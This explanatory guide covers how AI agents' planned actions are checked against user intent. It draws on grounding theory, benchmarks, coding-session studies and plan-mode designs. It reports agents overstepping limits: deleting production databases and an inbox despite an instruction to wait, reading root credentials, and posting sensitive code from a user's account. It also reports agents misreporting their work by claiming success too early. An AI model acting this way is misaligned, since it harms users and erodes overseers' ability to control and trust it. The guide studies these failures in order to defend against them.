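# Checking an AI agent's planned actions against what the user intended

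## What does it mean for a planned action to match what someone intended?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or buying things. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out, so an agent can follow an instruction exactly and still do something the user did not want. Checking a planned action against the user's intent means finding out whether it is what the user wanted before the agent acts. Designers have several ways to do this, most of which draw on older ideas about how people make sure they understand each other and how people control machines.

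### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot takes in text and gives text back. If the answer is wrong, the user reads it and asks again. An agent uses the same kind of model inside a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, runs its actions and shows them to the user. A tool is a program the model can call, for instance to list files or send an email. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, explains how a model uses tools. A message lists the available tools and how to address them. The model writes a message addressed to one of the tools, the tool runs, and its response is added to the conversation. The model then takes another turn, and the process repeats until it marks its turn as finished.

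To delete a file, the model writes a request and the harness carries it out. Before doing so, the harness can stop and show the request to somebody. A plan is the whole series of steps the agent means to take. The agent may never put its plan into words, and the plan often changes along the way because later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

Suppose Dana, who manages a small office, types to an AI agent, "Clear out last year's files from the shared folder." The agent finds 412 files with last year's dates. It can delete files, archive them or message the team. Dana has not said whether to delete or archive the files, or whether to tell the colleagues who also use the folder. Her instruction is underspecified, meaning that it omits something the agent needs to know or leaves it open to several readings. The agent plans to delete every file with last year's date and then report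 that the folder is clear. Each step is consistent with Dana's words, but she wanted the files archived because the accountant will ask for the invoices in spring. She didn't think to say so, and she hasn't thought about whether to tell the team.

### Words, outcome, limits, endorsement

Whether the plan matches what Dana wanted depends on what one compares it with, and there are four candidates.

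The words of the instruction are the easiest thing to check a planned action against, but also the least informative, since "clear out" could mean deleting or archiving. Even explicit words may not settle what the user intended. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to clean up an email account by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them so that the user can recover them.

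Dana also has an outcome in mind, probably a folder where people can find this year's documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to act, distinguishes what people ask for from the final goals behind the request. The model should interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten.

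Dana also takes some limits for granted, for instance that nobody should lose a document they still need. Askell and colleagues call these background desiderata, meaning standards that users might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who never thinks to say that the code should stay in the same programming language. A general question like "Is there anything else I should know?" will therefore probably not bring out the point about the invoices, but a specific one like "May I delete these 40 invoices?" probably will.

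What Dana would endorse on seeing the result can differ from all of these. She might see the archived folder, realise that the team used last year's templates every week, and wish the agent hadn't done what she intended. Or she might be delighted that the agent sorted the archive by client, even though she had never pictured that.

A user's intent is what they want the agent to do, including the outcome they want and the limits they would state if asked. The user's words are evidence of this intent. Their approval of the result is a better test, but it normally comes too late unless someone can show them the result, or a good approximation of it, in advance.

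### Mismatch, execution error, overreach

A mismatch is a planned action that differs from the user's intent, such as deleting Dana's files, whether or not it fits the words of the instruction. An execution error occurs when the agent carries out a correct plan incorrectly. For example, the agent may plan to archive last year's files, as Dana wants, but its command parses the dates incorrectly and also archives some of this year's. Dana could reasonably approve a description of that plan and still lose track of files she needs.

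OpenAI's 2025 text makes the same distinction. An assistant that deletes all the files when asked to "clean up my desktop" has misunderstood the task, while one that understands the task but gives a wrong medication dosage has made an execution error. OpenAI replaced the text in October 2026 with a version that has a new taxonomy of risks, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. If anything, the new version puts more emphasis on intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values.

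The distinction matters because a check that catches one kind of failure can miss the other. Comparing the plan with what Dana wants will not reveal a slip that exists only in the command. Testing the command on sample files may catch that slip, but it will not show that she wanted the originals kept. The distinction becomes less clear as plans get more detailed, because a plan that contains the exact command also contains the slip.

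Overreach is an action that goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. An agent asked to archive last year's files overreaches if it also clears the neighbouring folder because it looks untidy. In OpenAI's example, an assistant helping a user who is having trouble with a peer may suggest what to say, but must never message the peer on its own initiative. Similarly, Askell and colleagues say that a model working on code should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

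Overreach and mismatch overlap but are not the same. Deleting the 412 files was a mismatch, but hardly overreach, since Dana did tell the agent to clear them out. Clearing the neighbouring folder is overreach, even if Dana would be pleased with the result. OpenAI's rule is that the assistant stays within the agreed scope, even when an action outside it seems to be in the user's best interest, and asks the user if it needs a wider scope. Messaging the team is harder to classify, because it is a courtesy that comes with the job in some offices and an announcement nobody asked for in others. We can't tell which it is from a definition alone, without knowing more about Dana's office.

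### Why people check understanding before they act

People also have this problem with each other. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, argue that telling somebody something takes two steps. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. The utterance becomes part of their common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share, once both believe the listener has understood it well enough "for current purposes". Clark and Brennan call this process grounding. It never reaches perfect understanding, and people do not try for that.

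How thoroughly people check that they have understood each other depends on their purpose. A nod is enough for gossip, but callers who got a telephone number from British directory enquiries repeated it back word for word more than 70 percent of the time, because one wrong digit would have made the call useless. Two people in the same conversation can also have different standards, like a father who keeps testing whether his small son has understood the rules of a game long after the son is satisfied.

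Much of the evidence that a listener has understood comes from what they do next, with no extra effort. Clark and Brennan borrow an exchange from the Marx Brothers in which Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones", and Chico asks where he should meet him. The reply exposes the misunderstanding at once and does no harm. An agent's next action may expose a misunderstanding only by doing harm. "Sure, I'll clear out last year's files" acknowledges the request, as a nod would, but could mean either deleting the files or archiving them, and the user may not find out which until the files are deleted. A check before acting can reveal how the agent has read the instruction before any files are lost. If the agent says "I'll move these 412 files to the archive and won't message anyone", Dana can catch a misunderstanding in time, just as the caller could when the number was repeated.

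The theory also explains why instructions are so short. Clark and Brennan hold that people minimise their combined effort, and it often takes less effort to make a rough request and let the listener ask about it than to compose a flawless one. Dana's one-line request is therefore normal for someone used to listeners who ask questions. Where changing speakers takes a lot of effort, as in letters and email, people try to do more in a single turn. An agent that works alone for an hour from a one-sentence instruction is an extreme case of this.

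### Norman's two gulfs

*Cognitive Engineering* (Norman, 1986) starts from the fact that people have goals in their own terms, while machines have physical controls and states. Someone running a bath cares about temperature and total flow, but the two taps control hot and cold water separately. The gulf of execution is the distance from the person's goal to the operations the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance from the machine's state to a judgement about whether the goal is any closer.

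His example of crossing them is a writer who decides that a printed letter doesn't look right. "Improve the appearance of the letter" gives little hint of what to do. After some thought it becomes "change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs", then a replacement of one formatting code by another in the source file, then keystrokes. Finally the writer prints the letter again and compares it with each of those intentions in turn. (Norman uses "intention" for a decision to act, which is narrower than intent as defined above.)

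Dana's request is as general as the goal "improve the appearance" in Norman's example, and the agent makes every more specific choice. Norman's writer chose the block paragraphs, so they could not come as a surprise. Whether to delete or archive is a choice at that same level of detail, but the agent makes it where Dana can't see it. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023) make a related point about language models in general. The gulf of execution narrows because users no longer have to work out the commands, but the gulf of evaluation may widen because the output is harder to predict and judge. They add a "gulf of envisioning", the distance between what someone initially has in mind and a prompt that foresees what the model will do with it.

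In Norman's scheme, evaluation follows execution. This works for a letter that can be printed again, but it works badly when the effect is permanent or slow to appear. Norman complains of a refrigerator whose temperature took 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, by which time its owner had forgotten the adjustment. Similarly, a missing invoice can go unnoticed for months. Checking a plan moves the evaluation before the action, but Dana then has to evaluate a description of a folder that does not exist yet.

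### Before, during and after execution

*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI, applies the idea of grounding to present-day agents. It uses "common ground" to mean agreement that is good enough to work with, and does not suggest that agents understand as people do. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, notes that Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote that paper, was already warning in 1999 about "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users".

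Bansal and colleagues list twelve challenges. Three concern what the user must convey to the agent: the goal, preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. Five concern what the agent must convey to the user: before execution, what it can do and what it is about to do; during execution, what it is doing; and afterwards, whether there were side effects and whether it achieved the goal. The other four apply throughout: helping the user verify the agent's behaviour, keeping that behaviour consistent, choosing the level of detail, and deciding which past interactions to consider.

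One scenario from Bansal and colleagues is close to Dana's. A user sets up an agent to save space on a server by archiving or deleting old data. The agent deletes many files that look obsolete, including critical project documents the user had meant to review first. Bansal and colleagues conclude that an agent should get permission before actions that use up resources, are irreversible or might violate the user's preferences, and that it should perhaps go ahead with the rest without asking.

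If an agent asks about everything, the user may overlook the important requests. In another scenario, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every draft and schedule change. Among dozens of notices, the user misses the one that matters, about a post moved to coincide with a sensitive industry event. OpenAI has a similar concern that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could train the user to confirm automatically. This loss of attention from answering many approval requests is called approval fatigue. The scenarios are invented, so they make the mechanism plausible but don't show how often it occurs.

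### Intent that is unfinished, or moves

The discussion so far has treated Dana's intent as fixed, which is right for the choice between deleting and archiving, because she has an answer and merely left it out. But she hasn't decided whether to tell the team. If the agent asks, she will make up her mind on the spot, so the question will help create her intent.

Subramonyam and colleagues argue that people constantly adapt what they want to what they believe the system can do, and that research on interfaces has mostly taken the forming of intentions for granted. They describe a writer who plans a long section heading, pictures it on the page, and shortens it before typing a word. Norman likewise observed that evaluating an outcome often leads to new goals. Reading an agent's plan can have the same effect, because it helps the user picture the result. Dana may read "archive 412 files", notice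 the templates among them, and change her mind about what she wants.

Helping users phrase a task well at the start does not remove the difficulty of stating what they want. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a system that helps people formulate a task for a spreadsheet agent and asks them questions. Once the work was under way, users still had trouble saying what they wanted changed, and PISTA's aids rely on users already knowing their goals.

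Checks are also harder to evaluate when the user's intent changes, because a researcher has to decide beforehand what the user wants. The researcher then uses that fixed intent to measure the catch rate, which is the share of mismatched or harmful actions that a reviewer stops, and to count false alarms, which are wanted actions that a reviewer stops or questions.

### Five kinds of check

In a plan preview, the agent describes its steps before taking them. It can also ask a clarifying question to settle what the instruction means, such as whether "clear out" means delete or archive. The user and the agent can draw up a specification before the work starts, stating the required result precisely enough to check the work against it. An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse one particular action, while a standing rule covers a whole class of actions in advance. For example, Dana's agent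 might always be free to list files but never to delete one without asking. A second model can compare the planned action with the instruction and anything else known about the user's wishes, and stop the action if it doesn't fit them.

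## How do agents come to do what the user did not mean, and how often?

Dana's agent planned to delete files she needed because "clear out" can mean two things. Mismatches can also have other causes. An instruction can omit the goal, or the context needed to reach it, such as which of two folders is the right one. The user may assume a limit without stating it, or the agent may lose track of a stated limit partway through a long task. Even when the instruction is clear, an agent may do more than it was asked to. Several groups measured these failures in 2026 and found widely different rates, largely because they built their tasks differently.

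### When the goal, the context or the limits are unclear

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 tasks from two existing collections, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each task has one complete version and six underspecified ones. Each underspecified version either removes one kind of information or makes it ambiguous. That information is the goal (what result the user wants), the context (which files, sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent must not touch, and what needs approval). In one task, the user's complete request is for the number of lines in a named file. In the ambiguous-goal version, the user requests "a suitable summary" of the file, and in the missing-goal version, the user gives only the file's location.

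Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the complete version of the task, including requirements the agent was never given. A run counts as completed if the agent produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if it broke none of the intended limits. A successful run is both completed and compliant. The table gives the results as percentages of runs. Its last column is an estimate of what the agents could have achieved if their questions had been answered.

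| Version of the task | Completed | Compliant | Success | Agent asked | Success if answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
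| Limits missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Unclear goals cut completion by 57 points on average. Most of these runs did no damage. When the goal was missing, 80 percent of them left the work undone but stayed within every limit. Some of these agents behaved well, because they stopped to ask a question, got no reply and so could not finish. But in the one pairing of model and harness that Huang and colleagues examined closely, only 55 of 112 such runs contained a question.

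Unclear context cut completion by 51 points. It also led agents to use the most tokens (words or parts of words), about 67,000 more per run than with the complete version. They plausibly spent the extra tokens finding and comparing possible sources.

Unclear limits, by contrast, lowered completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73. When the limits were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with complete instructions, and every finished run broke a limit. In a task that involved creating a storage bucket, one agent finished all three runs with complete instructions and all three with the limits removed. In the runs without limits, it also read an account profile and a packet of root credentials, which a user who checked only the new bucket would not notice.

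The 73 points probably overstate how often an agent breaks a limit that the user merely forgot to mention. In the meeting-scheduling task, the missing-limits version drops the ban on opening protected profiles, but it also tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful" and removes the tool descriptions' warning that this material is private. An agent that opens it is arguably following instructions. The ambiguous-limits version is a somewhat fairer test because it still forbids retrieving clearly secret material, but its tool descriptions present the protected files as part of finishing the job and don't mention the credentials inside. I would therefore put more weight on the pattern, in which finished work hides a broken limit, than on the exact percentages.

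### What a question could have recovered

The agents in this benchmark could ask questions, but nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. They left the other runs alone. This assumes that the answer supplies everything missing and that the agent then works as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any limits the agent broke before asking, so the estimate is generous.

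Answering the agents' questions would raise estimated success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal is missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the limits are missing. The second gain is small because agents asked in only 4.9 percent of the runs with missing limits, compared with 31.8 percent of those with a missing goal. When agents did ask about missing limits, about 65 percent of the runs would have succeeded with an answer.

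A likely reason is that a missing goal hinders the agent's work, while a missing limit does not. Nothing in Dana's sentence shows that the invoices were left out, so an agent that asks only when it is stuck won't ask about them.

The harness also affects how often an agent asks. Averaged over the six underspecified versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs in the other three harnesses.

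### Acting on the wrong thing

Sometimes the user makes the action clear but not its target. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task from DevOps (building, releasing and running software). Typical tasks are deleting stale code branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

Each task comes in 32 wordings, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings vary in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared system. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording. Five combinations of agent and model ran the prompts with approval requests switched off. A program then compared the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent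 acted on something other than the intended object, an out-of-scope action if the agent did something broader or more destructive than necessary, or both.

Vagueness about the target had the largest effect. Among runs in which the agent acted, the share with a wrong target rose from 9.6 percent when the prompt named a unique object to 75.1 percent when it used the vaguest references, such as "the old one", which could fit several objects. The share with out-of-scope actions rose from 31.4 to 87.0 percent. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, raising the share with a wrong target from 31.9 to 50.4 percent, probably because an agent that knows the object can often work out what to do with it.

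Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but hardly more often as the possible damage grew. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would spread. A careful person might guess which temporary file to delete but would want to be sure before deleting a production database.

Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS in which an agent deleted the production database and its backups. The agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, but its instruction did not confine it to that copy.

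Overall, agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which they acted, depending on the agent and model. The range is 27.0 to 46.3 percent when runs in which the agent held back are included. These rates may not apply to current agents, because the models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, which are small and no longer recent. Each task also has only one accepted action, so some defensible choices may count as errors. The comparison between wordings is more informative, because the models and tasks were the same for each wording.

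### Doing more than the user allowed

An agent can also understand and finish the task but exceed its authority along the way. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and UNC-Chapel Hill found that agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs.

The paper defines authority for each task with what it calls an authorization contract, which consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of specific actions that fall outside the assignment. A run counts as overreach if the agent takes any action on the list, even if the action does no harm and the agent finishes the task. In one example, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Without the user's permission, the agent posts a reply from the user's account that includes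 sensitive code, and then reports the correct fix.

Zhang and colleagues drew the lists from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, collected from forums, news reports, legal and policy documents and research papers. They expanded the cases into 286 tasks by changing the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. The 14 kinds of pressure include an instruction with a vague scope, an expired instruction that remains in the agent's memory, and a large volume of material that makes it easy to miss an early detail defining what the agent may do.

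Four models ran the tasks in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort. Rates of overreach ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 percent across the combinations. More reasoning made almost no overall difference (19.3 percent at low effort, 19.1 percent at high). Agents overreached in 19.1 percent of the runs they completed, so finishing the task was not a sign that they had stayed within bounds. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overreach more often than malicious instructions planted in the agent's material (23.5 percent versus 17.6 percent).

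We can't infer that one in five everyday tasks ends this way, because every task in the benchmark is based on a known failure and puts some pressure on the agent. The benchmark also misses some failures, because it counts only the actions on its lists and its five-minute deadline excludes whatever goes wrong over hours of work.

Whether an agent has overreached is sometimes debatable. In one task, the user wants the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI agent also sends the venue, city and ticket tier. A human reviewer considered this overreach, while the model used to score the runs classified it as useful context. The two agreed on 97 of the 100 runs that both scored, so such cases do not change the overall rate much.

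Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. This association may not be causal, and the simulated user was unusually dependable because it refused every forbidden action the agent proposed. The questions also often came too late. In 214 of the 313 runs with both a question and overreach, the agent asked nothing until after its first forbidden action.

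### Corrections in real coding sessions

Benchmarks like these are designed to provoke failures. Records of ordinary work better show which failures users meet, but only when users object to them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software repositories. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, then a second pass to remove those that the conversation did not support, which left 16,118. Human reviewers examined 200 of these and judged 93 percent genuine.

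The most common complaint, in 38.3 percent of episodes, was that the agent had broken a limit the developer had stated. Agents misread the developer's intent in 27.0 percent of episodes and overreached in 10.2 percent. They misreported their own work in 22.6 percent, typically by claiming success too early, and wrote faulty code in 17.8 percent. An episode can fall into several categories. These figures probably undercount violations of unstated limits, because developers can more easily object when an agent breaks a rule they remember stating.

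Underspecified instructions explain only part of this. Tang and colleagues name them as a cause in 15.4 percent of all episodes, but in 44.1 percent of those where the agent misread the developer's intent. One developer wanted pagination (separate pages to click through), but the agent built a page that scrolls endlessly. In 4.3 percent of episodes the agent lost something from earlier in the conversation, such as a request to keep a particular file. Overreach often began when a developer asked a question to get an explanation and the agent took it as permission to change the code. The causes are less certain than the complaints, because the model's labels matched human experts' labels only 72 percent of the time, and about a quarter of episodes had no cause identifiable from the logs.

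Most episodes did no harm beyond wasting the developer's effort and reducing their trust. About 8.4 percent did easily reversible damage to the system, and 11 of the 16,118 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those 11, the agent crossed an explicit boundary, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. The number is low partly because people were watching the agents. Among episodes whose ending was logged, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3.0 percent and after the developer pushed back in 91.5 percent.

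Corrections became less frequent per turn between February 2025 and April 2026, but broken limits and false reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. Better coding ability may have removed faults that tests expose, leaving a larger share that only the user can recognise.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that across almost 18,000 sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns and interrupted the agent in another 4.5 percent, while agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. These are not rates of mismatch, because pushback includes reports that the code does not work, which is often an execution error, and some users changed their minds. The two studies are also not fully independent, since Tang and colleagues drew 5,785 of their sessions from an earlier release of the same collection. Both rely on developers who chose to make their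 sessions public.

### An instruction to ask first

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, although she had told it to wait for her approval. The Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Yue was using OpenClaw, a harness for agents that run on the user's own computer. Yue, who called the incident a "rookie mistake", had tried the setup on a test inbox for weeks and it had worked, but in her real inbox the agent lost her instruction to wait.

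Her instruction was clear. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the incident to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter version. The shorter version left out Yue's instruction. Work in the test inbox had apparently never reached the limit, so weeks of good behaviour there were poor evidence of how the agent would behave in a larger inbox.

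Yue could not use her phone to stop the agent. In a screenshot Willison (2026) describes, she sends it urgent messages while it runs commands to delete mail in bulk. She had to run to the computer to end the processes.

An instruction to ask first works only as long as the model still has it and follows it. Yue's agent could already delete email, and nothing outside the model blocked a deletion until she approved it. An approval prompt in the harness is enforced outside the model, so even if compaction erases the instruction and the agent tries to delete mail, the command does not run until the user approves it. The prompt has to cover every command that can delete mail, and it still depends on the user reading the request before approving it.

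## How can an agent show its plan before it acts?

Summer Yue told her agent to suggest changes and then wait, effectively a plan preview that depended on one sentence in a conversation. Many coding agents now have this process built into the harness, usually called plan mode. The agent explores without changing anything, drafts its steps, shows them to the user, and starts work only after the user approves.

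### From request to approval

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user turns on plan mode with a keystroke or by typing "/plan" before a request. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the model can then read files and run exploratory commands, but the harness blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Commands are harder to control than edits because one that looks exploratory can also change things. By default, a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reviews commands during planning. If the classifier is unavailable, the harness prompts the user about any command outside a built-in read-only list. None of these safeguards applies in terminal sessions that the user started with the option to bypass permission checks.

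The model then drafts the plan. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, an early 2026 version of the instructions for plan mode in the coding agent Codex, divides this work into three phases. The model explores the files, asks what the user wants, and then decides how to do it. It should not ask about anything it could look up. When a choice depends on the user's preferences, the model offers two to four options and recommends one. If the user doesn't answer, the model adopts its recommendation and lists it in the plan as an assumption.

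An agent that followed these instructions for Dana could find the 412 files and the archive folder by itself, but it would have to ask her whether to delete the files or archive them. If she ignored the question, the plan might include the line "Assumption: delete permanently", which would give her another chance to object.

OpenAI wants the finished plan to be "decision complete", meaning that whoever carries it out has no choices left to make. The plan lists the exact files to change, the edits, the tests to run and the conditions for success. Such a plan takes a while to write and read, so in January 2026 OpenAI added a checkpoint to Codex where the user approves a summary of three to five bullet points before the model drafts the full plan.

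When Claude Code users approve a plan, they also choose whether the classifier reviews the actions that follow or they review each edit themselves. If they don't want to approve it yet, they can keep planning and say what to change. They can also open the plan in a text editor and rewrite it. Shift+Tab normally switches between modes, but pressing it while the plan is awaiting an answer approves the plan, so a user could approve it by accident.

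Junie, an agent from the programming-tool maker JetBrains, shows its plan as a design document with separate tabs for requirements, technical design and testing. The user can revise the plan repeatedly, or save it without having Junie carry it out.

### What keeps the agent from acting early

A plan mode can tell the model not to edit files, or it can block edits from outside the model. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), the programmer Armin Ronacher found that Claude Code relied mostly on instructions. The harness repeatedly reminded the model that it was in a read-only phase, but the file-editing tools were still available, and the model apparently used one to write its plan. Anthropic's current documentation describes edits as blocked, so Ronacher's year-old account is a poor guide to how plan mode works now.

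Other products still rely on instructions, or did until recently. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Planning Mode in Practice* that only the prompt kept Codex from changing files in plan mode. The model almost always complied, but for high-stakes work Vaughan recommends planning on a throwaway branch, a separate copy of the code that the user can discard. According to Posit's *Plan mode*, its assistant can still edit files and run code while planning, and is only instructed to avoid doing so unless necessary.

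Codex users who want a firmer guarantee can switch to read-only mode, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* suggests for planning without changes. The operating system then enforces the limit through a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs. OpenAI explains that the sandbox also covers any program the agent starts, so the agent can't get around the limit by having another tool make the changes.

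The user or the agent also has to decide when a task needs a plan. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends one when a task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe. xAI's *Plan Mode* advises skipping it for renames, obvious fixes and changes that can be made in only one way. The agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous. That will help with ambiguity the agent notices, but probably not with limits the user left out. Agents rarely asked about such limits in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

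### Magentic-UI and Cocoa

Plan previews have spread beyond programming. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) notes that Google's Deep Research, which writes reports from web sources, drafts a new plan if the user types feedback on the old one. Two research systems give the user more control, and their designers have tested them with people.

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research prototype in which a team of agents browses websites, runs code and handles files. If the request is unclear, the lead agent asks a question. Otherwise it writes a list of steps in plain language, each with a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message, and no step runs until the user accepts the plan. A plan written as a Python program would be more flexible, but Mozannar and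 colleagues chose plain language because more people can read and correct it.

Some actions still need the user's approval after the user accepts the plan. The developer labels each type of action as always, sometimes or never irreversible. The harness asks the user before taking an action that is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and doesn't ask before one that never is, such as scrolling. For actions that are sometimes irreversible, such as clicking a button, a model decides whether the user needs to approve. If the work goes off course and needs a new plan, the lead agent drafts one and asks the user to approve it.

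Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o, completed 30.3 percent of the tasks on their own. They completed 51.9 percent with help from a simulated user, a second copy of GPT-4o that had a human-written plan for each task. They completed 42.6 percent when the simulated user was a stronger model without those plans.

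It is unclear how much of this gain came from reviewing the plan. The simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck, and in the version with the human-written plans it supplied the final answer itself in 18 percent of tasks. Each GAIA question also has one correct answer, so the experiment measures whether advice makes agents more accurate, not whether a preview reveals that an agent has misunderstood what the user wants.

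A study with 12 people comes closer to that. In an hour-long session, they used Magentic-UI to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare ticket prices for an aquarium, all at the same time. Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add preferences the agent could not have known. Five complained that plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step, and three that the system did not take up their changes. One participant discovered that the agent had assumed the user lived outside Washington state, which mattered for the ticket price. Mozannar and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the plans, so the study gives no catch rate. (The next section covers whether people notice errors in plans.)

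Cocoa, which Feng and colleagues built for scientists, divides the work between the user and the agent. The agent proposes a plan inside the document where the researcher is already writing. The researcher can edit or add steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. They then run the plan one step at a time and can correct a result before the next step uses it, such as by adding a paper that the agent's search missed. Dana might have the agent list last year's files, decide for herself which ones the accountant needs, and assign the remaining steps to the agent.

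This design responds to a weakness of plan modes, which Feng and colleagues argue separate planning and execution too rigidly. Dana can't sensibly approve step three if step one might turn up 40 invoices she had forgotten. In a lab study with 16 researchers, Cocoa gave users more control over the agent than a strong chat interface did, and was as easy to use. Seven researchers who used it for a week in their own work valued being able to state who would do what. Both groups were small and made up of specialists who already plan their projects in documents, and Dana may have less patience for assigning steps.

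### What the preview can show

Approving a plan means different things depending on what the screen shows. The table shows five previews of the same mistaken plan for Dana's folder.

| Form of preview | What Dana sees | What it exposes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in words | "Find last year's files, delete them, report back" | Deleting instead of archiving | Which files count as last year's |
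| Exact command | `find Shared -type f -newermt 2025-01-01 ! -newermt 2026-01-01 -delete` | Deletion, and the rule for choosing files | Which files fit the rule |
| List of changes | "Delete Invoices/March.pdf" and 411 similar lines | The invoices and the team's templates | Effects other than file changes, such as an email |
| Dry run | "Would delete 412 files", with their names | Slips in the command, such as a wrong date range | Effects that the trial does not imitate |
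| Predicted end state | The folder as it would look afterwards, with nothing under Invoices | Things that would be missing | How they went missing |

The exact command is the most precise of these but the least useful to Dana, who would have to know what `-newermt` means. That option selects files by when they were last changed. A template from 2019 that a colleague corrected last June therefore counts as one of last year's files, while an invoice from last December that somebody edited in January does not. The plan in words doesn't show this. A reader who knows the syntax could spot the problem in the command, but still wouldn't know whether the folder contains any such files.

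A list of changes can look identical to a dry run, but if the model writes the list, it is the model's account of what the command will do, and it may be wrong. In a dry run, the harness executes the command with its harmful part switched off, here by printing the names of the files instead of deleting them. The output therefore shows the command's own mistakes, so a dry run is the best of the five at revealing execution errors. It can still go out of date if a colleague adds files before the real run.

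Programmers can let the agent edit a copy and then list the changes, so nothing has to be predicted. The "/diff" command in OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* shows every line the agent has changed, so the user can review the edits before committing them to the project's history. The agent has already made the edits by then, but they are easy to discard. Dana's shared folder has no such protection unless someone sets it up.

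The predicted end state is closest to how Dana thinks about the job, since she pictures the tidy folder. She would probably notice an empty Invoices folder sooner than line 230 of a list. But the shared folder looks the same whether the agent archives the files or destroys them. The plan in words shows which it will do, but with this preview Dana would need to see the archive folder too.

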